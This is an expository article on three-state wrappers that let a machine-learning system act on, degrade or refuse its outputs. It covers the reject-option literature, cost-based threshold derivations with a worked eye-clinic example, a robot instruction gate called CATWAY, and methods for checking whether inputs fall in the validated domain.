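# Three-state wrappers for machine-learning outputs: when to act, degrade or refuse

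## What a three-state wrapper does

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that somebody wrote. A three-state wrapper is a layer of ordinary software around such a model that handles each of the model's outputs in one of three ways. It can use the output as it stands (act), finish the case by a weaker, less specific or more closely supervised route (degrade), or give no output, state the reason, and return the case to whoever sent it (refuse). The choice depends on whether the input is of the kind on which the builders validated the model, and on how likely the output is to be right.

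Without a wrapper, a model usually returns an answer for every input. A program that reads handwritten digits returns a digit whether it is given a clean 7, a smudge or a coffee stain. *Optimal Rejection Function Meets Character Recognition Tasks* (2022) uses the term forced decision-making for assigning every sample to one of the known classes. The answer for the coffee stain looks the same as the answer for the 7, so a clerk or database that receives both can't tell them apart. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, lists this as a drawback of machine learning. A model can be accurate overall and still fail badly on certain kinds of input, and in medicine or engineering a bad prediction can do serious harm.

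Better models make fewer errors, but they still make some. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several causes. Training data have gaps, and training tends to improve accuracy on common cases while causing mistakes on rare ones. Models also pick up accidental cues, such as the snow in the background that a bear-and-dog classifier relied on, and people mislabel some training images. Engineers therefore have to design the rest of the system around a component that will sometimes be wrong.

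A three-state wrapper is useful mainly in work like medical diagnosis, where a mistake can harm someone. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) distinguishes diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing from uses such as choosing the top story on a news site, where a mistake harms nobody and the goal is good average performance over billions of clicks.

Everyday machines show all three states. A bank's telephone line acts when it clearly picks up the word "balance" and reads the balance out. A telephone line degrades when the speech recogniser cannot make out the request and the call goes to a human agent, which is one of the examples of abstaining in *Learning with Rejection*. A driver-assistance system designed for freeways, daylight and good weather refuses by not switching on in fog.

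Much of the literature describes only two outcomes. Hendrickx and colleagues define a model with a reject option as a function that returns either a prediction or a special symbol for "no prediction". Returning that symbol is usually called *abstaining*. A three-state wrapper divides abstaining into degrading and refusing because the consequences can differ. The caller still hears the balance a few minutes late, while the driver in the fog gets no help from the system and has to steer. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) comes closer to this division, since it distinguishes giving no output from deferring to another model or to a human expert.

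### The basic sequence

A wrapper handles each input in five steps.

1. **Receive the input**, along with whatever comes attached to it, such as the type of camera or the age of the patient.
2. **Check the domain.** The domain is the range of inputs and conditions for which the builders validated the model. The check looks at the input alone and does not ask whether the output is right. In the simplest design, an input that fails goes straight to refusal.
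3. **Run the model and score its confidence.** A confidence score is a number that ranks outputs by how likely they are to be right.
4. **Compare the score with two thresholds.** Above the upper threshold the wrapper acts, between the two it degrades, and below the lower one it refuses. The costs of the possible outcomes fix where the thresholds lie.
5. **Act, degrade or refuse, and log the reason.**

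Hendrickx and colleagues describe the different strengths of steps 2 and 4. The filter in step 2 runs before the model and works with any model, including one already in service. It saves computation on the inputs it rejects and makes clear why they got no answer, but it has no information about where the model tends to go wrong. The confidence test in step 4 runs after the model and provides that information, but it is only as good as the score it uses.

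Builders can also train prediction and rejection together as a single model. The result may perform better, since each part adapts to the other during training, but this requires a new training procedure, and nobody can separate the effects of the two parts. A wrapper gives up the possible gain to keep the parts separate. SE-ML's *Design Hierarchical Fallback Architectures for Resilient ML Inference*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, also recommends this separation, with the routing logic in traditional software outside the model, where its behaviour is predictable and an auditor can follow it. The entry also recommends logging what triggered each fallback (the route that replaces the model's output), which level took over and what came out. A fallback happens within a single request, whereas rolling back to an older model changes how every later request is handled.

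### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe how a wrapper performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it acts. Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs on which it acts. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined both formally, and Ruggieri and Pugnana still use the same formulas. Let g(x) be 1 when the wrapper acts on input x and 0 when it does not, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Then, with averages over all the inputs that arrive:

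coverage = average of g(x)

selective risk = average of (loss × g(x)) ÷ coverage

In a simple example, a model's ten outputs are ranked by confidence score from 1 (highest) to 10 (lowest), and the outputs ranked 6, 9 and 10 are wrong.

| The wrapper acts on | Coverage | Wrong outputs used | Selective risk | Right outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all ten | 100% | 3 | 30% | 0 |
| the top eight | 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 0 |
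| the top five | 50% | 0 | 0% | 2 |

Dropping the bottom two cases removes only errors, because both outputs were wrong. Keeping five cases instead of eight removes the last error but also discards two correct outputs. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the curve commonly used to show this trade-off, which plots errors against rejections as the threshold moves.

All of this depends on the ranking. If the wrong output were at rank 1 instead of rank 6, the top eight would still contain one error, but cutting back to the top five would raise selective risk from 12.5% to 20%. A stricter threshold keeps a confident mistake and removes correct outputs ranked below it.

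Neither number means much alone, since a wrapper that never acts makes no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that in a favourable setting, where a perfect rule exists and the labels contain no noise, a learner can guarantee zero error by accepting an input only when every candidate rule that fits the training data gives the same answer. If the list of candidate rules is finite, the coverage of this strategy approaches 100% as training examples accumulate. Linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, form an infinite family. For them, some distributions of inputs force any learner that guarantees zero error to reject everything. This is the worst case, and the same paper gives much better results for more favourable distributions. Still, a builder who demands zero errors should expect lower coverage, perhaps much lower.

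### Two reasons for not acting

An input can be a hard case inside the domain or lie outside it. Abstaining on hard cases is called ambiguity rejection, and abstaining on inputs unlike the training data is called novelty rejection.

Hendrickx and colleagues describe two main sources of ambiguity. The first is overlap between classes, as when two patients have identical measurements but only one is ill. More training data will not help, because the measurements can't distinguish the two patients, but a further test might. The second is a model of the wrong form for the problem, such as a straight line fitted to a curved boundary. Novelty arises from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, inputs designed to deceive the model, and slow change in the world. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system whose novelty check withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

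Varshney explains why a confidence score often cannot catch both. Many classifiers draw a boundary between classes and measure confidence by distance from it. This works where training examples are plentiful, because the boundary lies in the region where the classes overlap, and an input far from it is safe. Where there are no training examples, the boundary's position depends only on the model's built-in assumptions. An input there may be far from the boundary and receive a high score that no evidence supports. Varshney advises dropping the usual confidence trigger for such inputs and always sending rare combinations of features to manual examination.

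The remedy can differ too. A second look or a little more information may settle a hard case inside the domain. The National Academies give the example of a car whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may be enough for the system to recognise the object. For an input from outside the domain, a second look may fail for the same reason as the first. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple. Passing the picture to a bird expert would achieve nothing, so the useful response is to tell the sender that this is the wrong tool. However, a person can sometimes read an input that the model cannot, and then degrading is better than refusing.

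The two reasons are not always easy to tell apart. In a comment on a draft of the NIST report, Thomas Boggs, of the contractor Leidos, distinguished a blurry picture of a bird, which holds too little information, from a sharp picture of a species that the system never learned. A check that only looks for birds will pass the sharp picture, but none of the answers the model can give is correct. If the domain means the range on which the builders validated the model, the unlearned species lies outside it, so builders have to define the domain by the model's possible answers as well as by how the inputs look. Even then the check will make mistakes, particularly when it is itself a machine-learning component.

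### Where the idea comes from

The confidence half of the wrapper is nearly seventy years old. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading printed characters, degraded by poor printing and equipment noise, as a problem in statistical decision theory. His system had one channel for each character and another for rejection. It minimised the expected loss from its decisions, using weights the designer set beforehand; an alternative version minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. VisionBib's annotated bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* credits this paper with introducing rejection into classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, added an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates.

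This theory covers only one of the two reasons for not acting, which is doubt between known classes. Dalitz points out in *kNN Confidence and Rejection* that Chow assumed all the classes and their probabilities were known beforehand, which rules out novel inputs. The 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener named the subject selective classification and centred it on the trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv later extended it to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. In their method, the user sets a tolerable risk and the classifier rejects as many inputs as it must to stay within that risk with high probability.

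Fail-safe engineering developed separately. Varshney lists devices that leave a system safe when something goes wrong, such as the electrical fuse, the dead man's switch on a train and the safety valve on a boiler, and presents the reject option as their counterpart in machine learning. The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues combines the two concerns in its Knowledge Limits principle, which relies on the same two signals as the wrapper: a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence is sufficient.

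### A running example

This example and its figures are invented. A clinic uses a tool that screens photographs of the eye for one disease. Its makers validated it on adults, with one type of camera. The tool receives 1,000 pictures a day, of which 950 are in the domain and 50 are outside it because they come from another camera, show a child's eye or show a different disease. The tool errs on 6% of the pictures in the domain and on all of those outside it.

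| | In the domain | Outside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures a day | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 57 | 50 | 107 |
| Error rate | 6% | 100% | 10.7% |

When the wrapper degrades, the picture goes to a reviewer at the clinic. When it refuses, the patient has to go elsewhere for an examination.

With no wrapper, coverage is 100% and the error rate is 10.7%. A wrapper with only a flawless domain check refuses the 50 outside pictures and acts on the other 950, and 57 errors remain, a selective risk of 6%. Suppose the wrapper instead has only a confidence score, which identifies every error inside the domain but gives high scores to everything outside it. It then acts on 943 pictures, 50 of them wrong, for a selective risk of 5.3%. Either signal alone, even in this ideal form, leaves about half of the errors in place. With both, the wrapper would act on 893 pictures without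 error, send 57 to the reviewer and refuse 50. No real check or score is that good, so a real wrapper will also send the reviewer pictures that the tool had read correctly, and send some patients on a journey they did not need.

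## Turning costs into two thresholds

A builder can use a few lines of algebra to calculate the wrapper's two confidence thresholds from the costs of the possible outcomes, instead of picking round numbers such as 0.9 and 0.5. The calculation assumes that the input lies in the domain and that the score is calibrated, so that outputs scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten.

### Chow's rule for two actions

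In the simplest case there is one alternative to acting. Suppose a right output costs nothing, a wrong one costs E, and rejecting costs R whatever the output would have been. If the output is right with probability p, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. That is no more than R when

p ≥ 1 − R/E

If a wrong output costs the eye clinic 20 and a refusal costs 4, Chow's rule says the clinic should use the tool's output whenever p, the probability that the output is correct, is at least 1 − 4/20 = 0.80.

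*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) describes a large literature that starts from the same set-up, with a rejection cost R fixed in advance below the error cost E. If there are only two possible answers, R must be less than half of E for the rule to reject anything, because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

The rule needs accurate probabilities. Chow showed in 1970 that when they are exact, the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) argues that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

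### Yao's rule for three actions

Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, extended this reasoning to three actions. He worked in rough set theory, which divides items into those that certainly belong to a category, those that certainly do not, and a boundary region between them. *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets* (Liu, Yao and Li, 2011) derives the thresholds step by step for a company deciding whether to invest in an oilfield.

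The derivation starts from a loss matrix, a table of what each action costs under each true condition. The clinic's matrix has six entries.

| Action | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 20 |
| Degrade | 1 | 6 |
| Refuse | 4 | 4 |

These figures are invented, like the rest of the example, but here is one way to arrive at them. A review takes 1 unit of the reviewer's time. When the tool is wrong, the reviewer misses the mistake one time in four, which adds a quarter of 20, or 5 units, on average. A refusal means the same journey for the patient whether the tool is right or wrong.

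Each action's expected cost is the average of its two entries, weighted by how likely each condition is:

act: 20 × (1 − p)

degrade: 1 × p + 6 × (1 − p) = 6 − 5p

refuse: 4

Acting costs no more than degrading when 20 − 20p ≤ 6 − 5p, which means p ≥ 14/15, or about 0.933. Degrading costs no more than refusing when 6 − 5p ≤ 4, which means p ≥ 0.40. So the wrapper acts when p is at least 0.933, refuses when p is below 0.40 and degrades in between.

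The general formulas come from the same two comparisons. Write a, d and r for the costs of acting, degrading and refusing, with a subscript 1 when the output is right and 0 when it is wrong. Then:

upper threshold α = (a₀ − d₀) ÷ [(a₀ − d₀) + (d₁ − a₁)]

lower threshold β = (d₀ − r₀) ÷ [(d₀ − r₀) + (r₁ − d₁)]

They hold under three conditions. When the output is right, acting must cost no more than degrading, and degrading must cost less than refusing (a₁ ≤ d₁ < r₁). When the output is wrong, refusing must cost no more than degrading, and degrading must cost less than acting (r₀ ≤ d₀ < a₀). Finally, α must be larger than β, which the first two conditions don't guarantee.

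Yao's "rejection" differs slightly from the wrapper's refusal, though the algebra is the same for both. An oil company that rejects a field has decided against it, and if the field is dry, that decision is correct and costs nothing. A wrapper that refuses has decided nothing about the patient's eye, so the bottom row of its cost table is 4 and 4 rather than 4 and 0.

### When the middle state disappears

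If the reviewer's time becomes scarcer and a review costs 3 instead of 1, the degraded row becomes 3 and 8, and its expected cost becomes 8 − 5p.

| Probability that the output is right | Act | Refuse | Degrade, review costs 1 | Cheapest | Degrade, review costs 3 | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 14.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | refuse | 6.5 | refuse |
| 0.60 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | degrade | 5.0 | refuse |
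| 0.80 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | degrade | 4.0 | all equal |
| 0.90 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | degrade | 3.5 | act |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 1.15 | act | 3.15 | act |

With the more expensive reviewer, α = 12/15 and β = 4/5, so both thresholds are 0.80 and there is no range between them. Chow's two-action rule gives the same threshold. The review desk works as it did before, but sending a picture there is no longer ever the cheapest choice.

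A builder can therefore test a proposed middle state with one calculation, by checking whether degrading costs less than acting or refusing at the probability where those two cost the same. A third option has the most to offer at that point, so if degrading doesn't cost less there, it won't at any other probability. In the clinic, with a review cost of 1, the middle state is worth having as long as the reviewer misses fewer than three in four errors. With a perfect reviewer, it is worth having as long as a review costs less than a refusal.

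Software that applies the two formulas without this check can make the wrong choice. If a review costs 3.5, α is 0.767 and β is 0.90, so a picture scored 0.78 is both above the threshold for acting and below the threshold for refusing. A program that tests the upper threshold first would act, at an expected cost of 4.4, when refusing would cost 4. Liu and colleagues keep a third threshold for this situation, which compares acting directly with refusing.

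Their oil figures show how much the width of the middle band can vary. For one type of field, the company should invest when the chance of oil is above 40%, decline to invest below 17% and investigate further in between. For another, further investigation is worthwhile only between 62% and 65%, so a company that kept a survey team for that type of field would seldom use it.

The matrix can also leave out the cost of reaching a decision, which Yao (2013), in *Granular Computing and Sequential Three-Way Decisions*, separates from the cost of the decision's result. Deferring a case to a later stage incurs the cost of both stages. If a first look costs 1 and a full examination costs 5, looking first lowers the total cost only when fewer than 80% of cases go on to the full examination. More generally, Yao concludes that staged decisions are better than a single thorough decision when the early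 stages settle most cases, and worse when most cases go through nearly all the stages.

### CATWAY, a robot gate built on a loss matrix

The most detailed recent test of derived thresholds concerns robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) built a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction (act), ask a question about it (degrade) or refuse it. The matrix has four conditions instead of "right" and "wrong": clear, ambiguous, infeasible (the robot lacks the object or the ability) and unsafe.

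| | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of executing | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Cost of asking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost of refusing | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Execute if the probability of "clear" is above | – | 5/6 | 2/3 | 18/19 |
| Refuse if it is below | – | never | 1/4 | 2/5 |

The last two rows apply Yao's formulas to cases where only two conditions are possible, "clear" and the one at the head of the column. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is ambiguous, the gate never refuses, because asking is cheaper than refusing under both conditions. When all four are possible, the gate executes if

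P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

and refuses if 4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) is above 3. The weight of 18 is the 20 for executing an unsafe instruction less the 2 for asking about it. Raising the 20 increases this weight and leaves the refusal rule alone, so a more safety-minded operator gets more questions and no extra refusals.

Derner asked a language model ten times which condition applied and once for graded scores of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression, fitted on 432 labelled household instructions, combined the answers and scores into four probabilities. Derner then tested this setup, without further changes, on three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. The test sets were 441 further household instructions, 181 instructions for two new settings (a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot), and 198 from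 TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark by other authors.

Three comparison methods used the model directly. The first prompted it for an action, the second also gave it the costs, and the third was an unguarded agent that wrote the robot's plan. Two other methods were gates set up using the same household data. The conformal set rule keeps a set of conditions large enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate, and generally triggers a question when several remain. The top-probability rule follows the most likely condition if its probability passes a single cut-off, and otherwise triggers a question.

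| Mean cost per instruction | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Direct prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Prompt stating the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Unguarded agent | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |
| Conformal set rule | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Top-probability rule | 0.367 | 0.077 | 0.117 |

On household instructions, CATWAY's mean cost was 0.28, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the three direct methods, and the difference was statistically significant in all 18 comparisons (three methods on six model configurations). The evidence is weaker elsewhere, with CATWAY's cost significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons in the new settings and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV, though never significantly higher. CATWAY also needed eleven model calls per decision, while each direct method needed one.

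The two gates fitted to labelled examples are a fairer comparison for CATWAY than the direct methods, which had none. Outside the household set, neither gate differed significantly from CATWAY. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from fitting a gate to labelled data, and the results show little clear advantage from deriving regions from costs when the robot changes.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions under any configuration, even after a scripted user insisted. The conformal set rule also executed none, and the prompt stating the costs executed only four across all six configurations before any follow-up, too few to distinguish the methods statistically. CATWAY's caution also led it to execute fewer of the clear household instructions, 72% compared with 92% for the direct prompt. Derner defined the 120 candidate designs after seeing test results, although he used only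 calibration data to choose CATWAY from them. All the decisions were about text, and no robot carried them out.

The most useful finding for a builder comes from a simpler gate that used only the ten votes. The votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of calibration instructions, depending on the configuration. Ten votes out of ten do not justify a probability of 1, so the gate added a small number ν to the count for each condition before converting counts to probabilities. After ten votes for "clear", the probability of "clear" is (10 + ν)/(10 + 4ν), and that of each other condition is ν/(10 + 4ν). With these probabilities, the execution rule becomes 10 + ν > 25ν, which holds when ν < 5/12 (about 0.417).

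For two of the six configurations, the ν fitted on household data was above that, at 0.447 and 0.562. Their gates could not execute any clear instruction, because even ten agreeing votes did not pass the threshold. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, this did little harm on household instructions, where 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong. In the new settings, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were right, so the gate asked a needless question each time. On TRUST-NAV, both gates had a cost of 0.49 per instruction, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 for CATWAY with the same two models. Gemma's gate would have worked well if its fitted ν had been one step lower on the search grid, at 0.398.

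The problem here was the votes, not the loss matrix. The thresholds assume a probability that varies smoothly, but near-unanimous votes produce only a few values. CATWAY avoided this because its graded scores still varied when the votes did not. Before deploying any wrapper, a builder should check that some realistic inputs score above the upper threshold. In the clinic, the wrapper would never act if no score passed 0.93.

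### Where the cost figures come from

Liu and colleagues say estimating losses is a main difficulty in applying the method. Some losses can be taken from financial accounts. The *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (2026) gives the example of a bank that expects to lose 100 if an approved borrower defaults and forgoes 30 when it turns away a safe one. If the bank could only approve or reject, it should approve when the chance of repayment is at least 100/130, or about 77%. An injury or a patient's wasted day has no such price. Derner calls his own loss matrix a statement of preference rather than an estimate, and he did not get it from people who operate robots.

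A builder can set both thresholds without estimating all six costs. Multiplying every cost by ten changes neither threshold, nor does adding the same amount to every entry in one column. The upper threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost a review saves when the output is wrong (20 − 6 = 14) to the cost it adds when the output is right (1). A builder can therefore ask clinicians how many unnecessary reviews they would accept to have one wrong output reviewed. If they say 14, the upper threshold is 14/15.

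Some of the costs in the degraded row can be measured. Derner shows that the cost of asking should equal the cost of the question plus the expected cost of what the robot does after the reply. His figure of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction fits a question that costs 1 and a one-in-twenty chance that the robot then executes the instruction, at a cost of 20. The clinic's cost of 6 has the same structure, and a trial with known errors would show whether the reviewer misses one in four.

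Some of the costs will still be guesses, so the builder should check how the thresholds change when those costs vary. *Decision-theoretic rough sets based on time-dependent loss function* (2015) derives thresholds for losses that change over time, including losses known only as a range. A simpler method is to recalculate the thresholds at both ends of the range, changing every entry that depends on the uncertain figure. In the clinic, for example, the cost of an error also affects the degraded row, because the reviewer misses some errors.

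| Cost of an error | Cost of degrading when the output is wrong | Act from | Refuse below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.867 | never |
| 20 | 6 | 0.933 | 0.40 |
| 40 | 11 | 0.967 | 0.70 |

The lower threshold moves much further than the upper one. If an error costs 10, the clinic should never refuse a picture inside the domain, because a review costs at most 3.5 and a refusal always costs 4. If an error costs 40, it should refuse everything below 0.70. The same table also covers cases where different kinds of error have different costs. If missing the disease costs 40 and a false alarm costs 10, the wrapper should act on "healthy" only at 0.967 or above, but on "diseased" at 0.867 or above.

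How far a threshold moves is a poor measure of how much the uncertainty matters. A shift from 0.933 to 0.967 could send hundreds of pictures to the reviewer or almost none, depending on how many scores fall between the two values. Rerunning stored scores under each matrix and counting the cases that change state gives a better measure. A wrong choice close to a threshold adds little expected cost, though. At a probability of 0.92, acting has an expected cost of 1.6 and degrading 1.4.

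Derner ran this kind of test by applying ten other cost matrices to his stored probabilities. As the cost of executing an unsafe instruction rose from 5 to 100, CATWAY's mean cost in the new settings stayed between 0.050 and 0.091. It was more sensitive to the cost of asking a question, and its household cost rose from 0.277 to 0.432 under a matrix that raised that cost. For a wrapper that relies heavily on its middle state, the cost of that state is probably the most important one to estimate carefully.

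### Fixing an error rate or a review budget instead

A builder who can't defend any cost figures may still have an error limit to meet. The builder can then set the upper threshold from a tolerable selective risk, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do. An error target is easy to explain to a regulator, but it doesn't show how many outputs the wrapper must degrade or refuse to meet it.

An error target is also easy to confuse with a threshold. In the clinic, α = 0.933 allows a 6.7% chance of error on the least certain picture that the wrapper acts on. The average error rate over all the pictures it acts on is lower, because most of them score above the threshold. A builder who wants an average error rate of 5% and sets the threshold at 0.95 will withhold more correct outputs than necessary.

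The other option is to fix the number of reviews. If the reviewer can read 60 pictures a day, the wrapper sends the 60 that would benefit most from review. This keeps the queue manageable, but on a day with many poor pictures the wrapper has to act on some it would normally send for review.

Both limits imply costs that are worth working out. With the clinic's other figures fixed, α = 1 − c/15, where c is the cost of a review. If the budget forces the clinic to set α at 0.90, the clinic is treating a review as if it cost 1.5. If its managers think a review costs only 1, they have an argument for hiring another reviewer.

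### Training a model to choose the third state

Another approach is to train the model itself to defer. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, trained a language classifier to answer YES, NO or TBD. Most of the training data were pairs of sentences in which the first supports the second (YES), contradicts it (NO) or leaves it open (TBD). For example, "The manager approved one new project" leaves open whether the manager approved all of them. The argument for this approach is that the model can learn to recognize missing evidence, whereas a threshold treats all low scores the same.

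The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test examples. TBD was its weakest class. The model answered YES or NO on 2,872 of the 14,064 true TBD cases, about a fifth. Many of these mistakes had high scores (the mean was 0.74 for TBD cases called YES), so adding a moderate score threshold would miss many of them.

Chandrasekaran compares the three-class model with a version that has to answer YES or NO, which necessarily scores zero on TBD because it cannot give that answer. He also applies confidence thresholds to the three-class model, which improve results on the cases that remain. He does not make the comparison a builder would want, with a model trained only on YES and NO that uses thresholds derived from costs and defers as often as the three-class model. Without that comparison, there is no evidence that learning the third class works better than calculating it.

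Even when a model learns to defer, choosing the most probable of three labels gives the lowest expected cost only if every confusion costs the same. Chandrasekaran's results fit that assumption, with 2,872 cases of answering when the model should have deferred and 2,878 of the reverse. He notes that the first kind of mistake can cost more, and leaves the cost matrix to the user.

The two approaches can work together if the builder keeps conditions separate from actions. Insufficient evidence is a condition of the input whose probability a model can learn to estimate, but whether to send the case to a reviewer depends on the current cost of a review. CATWAY estimates the probability that an instruction is ambiguous, then uses the matrix to determine whether to ask. When the cost of asking changes, the operator edits one row without retraining anything.

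## Checking whether an input is in the domain

The two confidence thresholds apply only to inputs inside the domain, so the wrapper also needs a description of the domain that a program can check inputs against. "Photographs of adult eyes" is a start, but it doesn't specify whether the wrapper should accept a scan of an old print.

### Writing the domain down

*Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) treats the domain, which it calls the application scope, as a statistical population. Statisticians usually describe a population by time, place and subject matter. The paper's example is all valid traffic signs in Germany as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. This excludes, for example, a French sign, a sign seen from the cab of a lorry, and a sign introduced in 2017.

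For the eye clinic, the list might look like this:

| Condition | What the wrapper reads |
|---|---|
| The patient is 18 or older | Date of birth in the clinic's records |
| The picture comes from the validated camera | Camera model in the file header |
| The picture is in colour and has full resolution | The file itself |
| The picture is no blurrier than those in the validation study | A sharpness test |
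| The picture shows the back of an eye | A small classifier |
| The eye has no disease that the tool never learned | Nothing available |
| The validation is still current | Today's date |

The sixth condition is hard to check because nobody knows before the examination what other diseases the eye has. A builder should still keep the row, because without it the list would describe the clinic's database instead of the validation study. The builder should mark the row as untested and look for an indirect check.

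The list of conditions must also match the validation data. Kläs points out that a measured error rate holds in use only if the test data were representative and the model is used within its scope. If the validation study included only two patients over 85, the condition "18 or older" is too broad because it includes ages the study barely tested.

### Explicit rules and quality tests

Rules that compare a field with a limit are the easiest checks to run, and they let the wrapper give the sender a usable reason for a refusal ("patient under 18"). Suppose the clinic receives 50 out-of-domain pictures a day, of which 20 come from another camera, 15 show children and 15 show another disease. Rules for camera and age would catch the first 35, provided the records are correct. The wrapper should treat a blank date of birth as neither a pass nor a failure, and can degrade by asking a clerk to fill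 it in.

Rules cover only the boundaries that someone considered at design time. For other boundaries, Kläs suggests novelty detection, which compares each input with the data the builders used.

Input-quality tests measure properties such as focus, exposure and resolution. They need to be separate from the model because, as Kläs explains, training tends to discard this information. Knowing that a picture has low resolution doesn't help a model recognise the object in it, but it helps a great deal in judging how likely the answer is to be wrong.

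A low-quality input can still be in the domain. Rain is a normal condition for a car that reads German traffic signs, and although it makes errors more likely, the validation still applies. A builder can therefore use a quality measure both to set a hard limit at the worst quality the validation covered and to estimate how the error rate varies with quality above that limit.

### Distance from the training data

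A learned check represents each input as a set of numbers, called features, and measures how far they are from the features of the training data. For images, the features usually come from one of the model's last layers.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together. Take two features of an eye photograph, the brightness at the centre and the brightness at the edge, each measured in standard deviations from its average. In the training pictures they rise and fall together, with a correlation r of 0.8. For a picture with values x and y, the squared distance is

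d² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Picture A is bright all over, with x = 2 and y = 2. Picture B is bright at the centre and dark at the edge, with x = 2 and y = −2.

A: d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 4.4

B: d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 40

A rule that accepts each feature within 2.5 standard deviations passes both pictures. The Mahalanobis distance separates them, because bright pictures are common in the training data and B's combination of features is uncommon. If the features followed a bell curve, 5% of in-domain pictures would have a d² above 6.0, and a cut-off there would pass A and stop B. Real features rarely follow a bell curve closely, so it is safer to set the cut-off from in-domain pictures that were not used to fit the distance.

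A nearest-neighbour check doesn't assume that the training data have a particular shape. It measures the distance from the new input to, for example, the tenth-closest training example, so that one odd training picture can't make another odd picture appear to be in the domain. This suits data that form several separate clumps, but the wrapper has to store and search the training features.

Energy scores use the model's output to estimate whether an input is in the domain. A classifier gives each class a raw score and then converts these scores to probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Raw scores of 8 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.97%, and so do raw scores of 1 and −7. The energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated raw scores, which is −8.0 in the first case and −1.0 in the second. Unfamiliar inputs often produce small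 raw scores and so a higher energy, but this is not guaranteed.

Energy scores and features from a late layer both require the model to run first, so rejecting an input with them saves no computation. They also miss some of the same things the model misses. If the model learned during training to ignore colour casts, a picture with a strange colour cast can have features very close to those of normal pictures.

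### Fraunhofer IESE's uncertainty wrapper

In *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, Kläs and Sembach (2019) of Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, introduced a design that combines a domain check with quality tests. Their uncertainty wrapper outputs a single number, an upper limit on the probability that the model is wrong in the present case. The surrounding system determines how to use that number, so the design could supply the score for a three-state wrapper.

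The design separates three sources of uncertainty. Model fit covers the error that remains even under good conditions. Input quality covers the additional error caused by rain, blur or a dirty lens. Scope compliance covers the chance that the model is being used outside its domain.

*A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes a scope model that collects facts such as the car's GPS position, and a scope compliance model that turns them into a probability that the input is outside the domain. A separate quality model measures conditions such as rainfall, and a decision tree turns the measurements into an error estimate. None of these parts uses the internal workings of the machine-learning model.

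Builders make the tree in two steps:

1. **Find the groups.** An algorithm receives many cases, each with its quality measurements and a note of whether the model was right. It splits the cases by one measurement at a time (rain above 3 mm an hour, say) so that right and wrong outputs separate as well as possible. The groups at the ends of the branches are the leaves.
2. **Count the errors.** Fresh cases, representative of the domain, go through the finished tree. For each leaf, the builders count the errors and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen confidence level.

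The upper limit matters because a small leaf can be free of errors by luck. If n independent cases in a leaf contain no errors, a standard upper limit on the error rate at 99.9% confidence is 1 − 0.001^(1/n). That is 12.9% for 50 cases, 3.4% for 200 and 0.7% for 1,000. The eye clinic acts only when the chance of error is at most 6.7%, so a leaf would need at least 101 error-free cases before the wrapper could act there. Repeatedly splitting the data soon produces leaves too small to meet this requirement.

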